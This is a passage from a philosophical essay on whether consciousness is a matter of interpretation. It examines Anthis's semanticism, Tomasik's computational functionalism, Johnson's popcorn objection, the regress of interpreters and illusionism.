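5. Therefore, consciousness does not exist as a property of the kind people assume.

Anthis invents the word "baltad" to illustrate this. He points to one of several shapes on a piece of paper and calls it a baltad. If he has no definition in mind, nobody can find out which other shapes are baltads by measuring them. He thinks we are in the same position when we point to our own experience and ask whether a program has it too. Even the claim that a program has a 10% chance of being conscious would be incoherent, because we have not said what would make it true. He would ask instead which mental capacities the program has, and which capacities we want to count as consciousness.

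Premise 3 is so demanding that it implies wetness, brightness and baldness do not exist either, and Anthis accepts this. He does not object to calling things conscious as loosely as we call lamps bright. A reader of SelfAwarePatterns' *Consciousness semanticism*, a blog post about his paper, objected that yellow and the Appalachian Mountains exist even though they also have imprecise boundaries. The blogger replied that these are categories we make, and that he would rather call consciousness one too than say it does not exist.

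A category with a vague boundary can also have clear cases. A man with no hair is bald, even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs he would need to stop being bald. An awake person with a toothache could be just as clearly conscious. Anthis denies this, and says that even someone who knew everything could classify nobody except, perhaps, herself. To support that, he needs to show not just that the boundary is vague, but that our examples give us no guidance about any other case.

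Anthis's baltads give no guidance here because he stipulates that the name picks out no underlying kind. "Gold" did pick one out. Prospectors could mistake pyrite for gold long before anyone defined gold by its atomic number, although Anthis says people could discover whether a lump was gold only after they had decided on that definition. Whether consciousness is more like gold or more like being a baltad depends on what conscious brains have in common, which we can't learn from an argument about definitions.

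### What "many computations" could mean

The claim that many computations could be conscious has three readings:

- Several types of computation are each enough for consciousness.
- One system can run several computations that are each enough for consciousness.
- The word "conscious" could name any of several classes of computation, and nothing decides which.

If several types of computation are each enough for consciousness, then consciousness is a broad kind, like eyes. A human eye has one lens, a fly's eye has hundreds of small ones, and a scallop's eye forms an image with a mirror. "Eye" covers all three, but whether an animal has eyes does not depend on who observes it. Suppose that one computation is enough for pain in mammals and a different one is enough in octopuses. If there is a fact about whether an animal runs each of them, there is also a fact about whether it runs at least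 one. The short argument therefore fails at the step from "there are several conscious computations" to "nothing singles them out."

Tomasik (2014) proposes in *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* that every computation has its own kind of consciousness. On his view, a worm's is very different from ours, and a giant lookup table's is shallower. Since he counts any lawlike physical change as a computation, he calls his view a kind of panpsychism. But if lawlike change were enough, a system would be conscious whether or not anyone interpreted it as computing. People would choose only which kinds of consciousness matter most, which is the question Tomasik takes up next.

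The second reading fits Chalmers's computer with two minds, both of them objective. Suppose one mind has a toothache and the other is enjoying music. Asking whether the computer is in pain would be misleading, like asking whether a house is asleep when one resident is asleep and the other is cooking. The argument fails here because it assumes that a system can have only one set of experiences, so somebody has to choose which.

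We draw the boundary of consciousness ourselves only if the word "conscious" could name more than one class. Suppose the brains of all awake adults share information widely among their parts and also track their own states, while stones do neither. Researchers then discover an animal whose brain shares information widely but does not track its own states. If neither the way people have used "conscious" nor anything in the world favours one of these properties over the other, we can make the word precise by either including the animal or excluding it.

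Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, explain how a word's meaning can be indeterminate without anyone noticing. Physicists do not need to decide whether "atom" means something with a nucleus, because all atoms have nuclei and the word applies to the same things either way. But a discovery can force people to decide what a word means. Scientists once believed in caloric, a fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones. When they learned that there was no such fluid, they concluded that caloric did not exist, although they could have said that caloric was a form of energy. When astronomers learned that no celestial spheres carry the stars, they made the opposite choice and went on calling them stars. Brown and Papineau think earlier usage allowed either choice in both cases.

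Some disputes about consciousness may be like this. Higher-order theorists hold that a mental state is conscious only if the person is aware of being in it, and first-order theorists reject this requirement. *Verbal Disputes in the Theory of Consciousness* (2018) argues that this dispute is verbal.

Even if we have to choose what "conscious" means, the choice is limited. In the example, adults count as conscious and stones do not whichever property we choose, and no system has either property because of how somebody interprets it. Having to choose a meaning also doesn't show that we decide what the animal feels. Anthis quotes Papineau's view that there is nothing vague about "how it is for the octopus itself", only about whether our concept of pain includes it. To conclude that we decide what the animal feels, we would have to assume that its experience is nothing more than the processes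 we are labeling. Tomasik assumes this, but the number of possible computations does not establish it.

### Did the popcorn torture anyone?

In *Against Functionalism*, Michael Edward Johnson (2017) of the Qualia Research Institute criticises the Foundational Research Institute, which Tomasik co-founded to study how to reduce suffering. Johnson thinks a theory that leaves so much to choice cannot guide ethics. He asks us to imagine shaking a bag of popcorn. Under some contrived reading of the moving kernels, we have simulated a person being tortured, and under other readings we have not. "Did you torture anyone?" he asks, and he thinks a functionalist has to say both yes and no. If no reading is the right one, nobody can find out which systems suffer or settle disagreements about it.

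Functionalists who accept Chalmers's causal conditions can exclude the popcorn for the same reason they exclude the wall. If the bag of popcorn did meet the conditions for the torture computation, it would be suffering on their view, whatever else it was computing.

The example is a bigger problem for Tomasik, because he agrees with Searle that computations are observer-relative and calls them "fictional". In another essay for Reducing Suffering, he describes a machine that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010. It could be adding 1 and 1 to get 2. If we read the digits from right to left, it turns 8 and 8 into 4, and if we instead swap 0 and 1, it turns 14 and 14 into 13. As with the logic gates, these readings only change labels. Finding torture in the popcorn would take much more than relabeling, and Tomasik would give such a contrived reading very little weight.

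Johnson's better example is a real disagreement between Tomasik and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both think of minds as computations. Tomasik believes that many animals suffer, while Yudkowsky is confident that animals are not conscious, because they lack higher-order reasoning. They could agree about every computation in a chicken's brain and still disagree about which ones count as suffering. Chalmers's conditions would not resolve this, because they only determine what a brain computes.

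Johnson thinks Tomasik's appeals to reduce suffering seem to make sense only because readers assume suffering is more definite than Tomasik's theory allows. Johnson illustrates the problem by spelling "suffering" backwards. If someone told us that "gnireffus" is the most terrible thing in the universe, but that there is no objective way to tell whether a system has any, we would have good reason to ask what we were supposed to prevent.

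Tomasik answers that suffering can matter even if it has no sharp boundary. If physicists discovered a "pain particle" that was present whenever something suffered, we would still have to choose to care about it, and he sees no reason why that choice would be less arbitrary than caring about certain processes in brains. We also don't stop caring about something when we learn what it consists of. Ice cream, for example, tastes just as good to someone who knows it is an arrangement of atoms.

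In the essay published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, he proposes that we describe how insects react to injury and what happens in their nervous systems, and then decide how much those processes matter to us, rather than seek a yes-or-no answer to whether insects feel pain. He thinks this need not omit anything ethically important, since we could still tell a person in agony from one who is asleep by their brain activity and their reports.

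The pain particle shows that facts alone do not make us care about anything. But Johnson asked for a way to find where the thing we already care about occurs, and the particle would provide one. We could not tell from Tomasik's list of an insect's reactions whether any of them hurt, unless he is right that whether they hurt is not a further question.

Johnson thinks a theory of consciousness has to settle disagreements, so functionalism fails at its main task. Tomasik thinks the lack of an answer teaches us something about the concept of consciousness. Anthis similarly observes that biologists can study how viruses work without settling whether viruses are alive. He also points out that a belief's moral importance is not evidence that it is true. This is a fair answer to Johnson's complaint, because there may be no test for consciousness even if that would be bad news for anyone who wants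 to prevent suffering.

Johnson also doubts the comparison with life. Biologists replaced the idea of a life force with particular processes, such as self-organisation. But Johnson says that people who try to break consciousness down in the same way, including himself, Tomasik and Muehlhauser, become less certain about what matters. He takes this as a sign that consciousness may be a real thing and not a bundle of processes. This is weak evidence, because we would expect the same uncertainty if consciousness were just a complicated bundle of processes. Johnson's approach assumes that a mathematical object can represent any experience exactly. It would settle a dispute about a chicken only if someone could show which object, if any, represents the chicken's experience.

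Tomasik hopes that people will move closer to agreement by combining empathy, the principle of not discriminating unfairly and knowledge of the brain. Johnson replies that people can converge on the truth only if there is a truth to converge on. He is right, but people can also agree on a standard without discovering a truth, as they do about which side of the road to drive on. In a conversation that Open Philanthropy recorded, Tomasik and Muehlhauser considered a modest test of their own disagreement, in which both would learn many more facts and see which way their moral intuitions moved. They might learn from the result what they would value after reflection, but it would leave open the realist's question of what a chicken feels.

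### Who interprets the first interpreter?

If consciousness depends on a classification, and only a conscious being can classify anything, Searle's regress of interpreters seems to return. Two people could not stop it by classifying each other as conscious, because each would already have to be conscious to classify the other.

Tomasik can reply that a classifier need not be conscious. A coin-sorting machine separates coins by size and weight, and few people think it has experiences. He believes the human brain contains a "unitary subject of experience" classifier, which responds to certain systems, most strongly to the brain it is part of. He calls this response a projection, even when people apply it to themselves. On this view, the series of interpreters ends with an ordinary physical process.

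This reply works only if the classifier is a physical mechanism. If it is a computation, and computations are as fictional as Tomasik says, then the brain contains a classifier only under some interpretation, and we have to ask whose interpretation that is. Tomasik can avoid this question by pointing to the mechanism's physical effects. When someone has an experience, signals in her brain eventually make her say "That feels like something", and they would do so even if nobody described them as computing.

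Tomasik also has to deny that a classifier's verdict can make something conscious. Otherwise, we could give a stone experiences by building a machine that printed "conscious" whenever it detected a stone. On his view, the verdict affects only what we call the stone. Similarly, the processes in Ann's brain occur whether or not anyone classifies them. This removes the regress, but it leaves observers to decide little more than what to call those processes. Ann's consciousness depends on other people only in the way that whether a dandelion is a weed depends on gardeners, whose label doesn't change how the plant grows.

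A toothache does not seem to be like that. It seems to hurt whether or not anyone classifies it, including the person who has it. In an exchange with Tomasik in Reducing Suffering, Adriano Mannino says he knows what pain is because he sometimes has it, and *this* is what he means by "pain". Tomasik replies that we could define "electron" by pointing to one, because all electrons are physically identical. But minds differ, so pointing to one mind does not tell us how similar another has to be to count.

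That is a reply about other minds, and it does not show that Mannino's own pain needed a label. Anthis accepts the distinction. He accepts that a person can refer directly to her own experience, but denies that this reveals a general property that other systems either have or lack. He compares her to the first person in a queue. Nobody else can be first while she is, but other people can work out what she sees from there and how pleased she must be. The comparison will convince only those who already think that people can learn everything about a toothache from the outside. And by accepting that she can refer to her own experience, Anthis allows at least one case of consciousness that no choice of boundary created, and every reader can say the same of her own experience.

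### Could it merely seem to hurt?

Illusionists try to explain why a pain seems to need no classification. They hold that experiences do not have the special felt qualities they seem to have, and that the brain misrepresents its own states. Searle would object that if someone seems to herself to be in pain, she is already having an experience. Illusionists can answer that "seems" has two meanings. In one of them, a thing can seem a certain way to someone because she judges it to be that way and is disposed to say so, even without a further felt quality.

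Tomasik suggests an exercise for people who find this hard to believe. When they think that experience must be more than the activity of neurons, they should ask what caused that thought. He answers that physical processes in the brain caused it, and that those processes are what we call consciousness. *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* offers a similar explanation, which predicts that agents with a certain kind of brain would be puzzled about their own consciousness even in a purely physical world.

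If such an explanation worked, our puzzlement would be poor evidence for anything non-physical. But it might explain only why someone thinks and says that her tooth hurts. *Locating Consciousness* argues, against illusionism, that experience really is qualitative and that a theory of consciousness has to explain its qualities. The two sides disagree about whether anything is left to explain once we know why she makes her judgements. We cannot resolve this by studying her judgements more closely, because both sides expect her to make the same ones.

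Tomasik at one point calls consciousness a fiction, but he means only that it is a fiction in the way that nations and tables are, not that nobody has experiences. He immediately adds that "fiction" is too strong, because the word "consciousness" marks real differences, such as whether information is available throughout a person's brain.

Brown and Papineau think that illusionists and many other physicalists disagree only about words. Both groups believe that everything concrete is physical. Illusionists think that the concept of consciousness requires something non-physical, so they conclude that nothing is conscious, just as no fluid turned out to be caloric. The other physicalists think that consciousness exists and that people were wrong to believe it was non-physical, just as stars exist although people were wrong to believe that spheres carried them. If Brown and Papineau are right,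 past usage lets us choose whether to say that nobody is conscious or that consciousness is physical.

This choice is more alarming than a choice about octopuses because it also applies to us. But it would not make a toothache depend on an interpreter, because the sufferer's brain would be in the same physical state, and would affect her behavior in the same way, whichever way we chose to speak.
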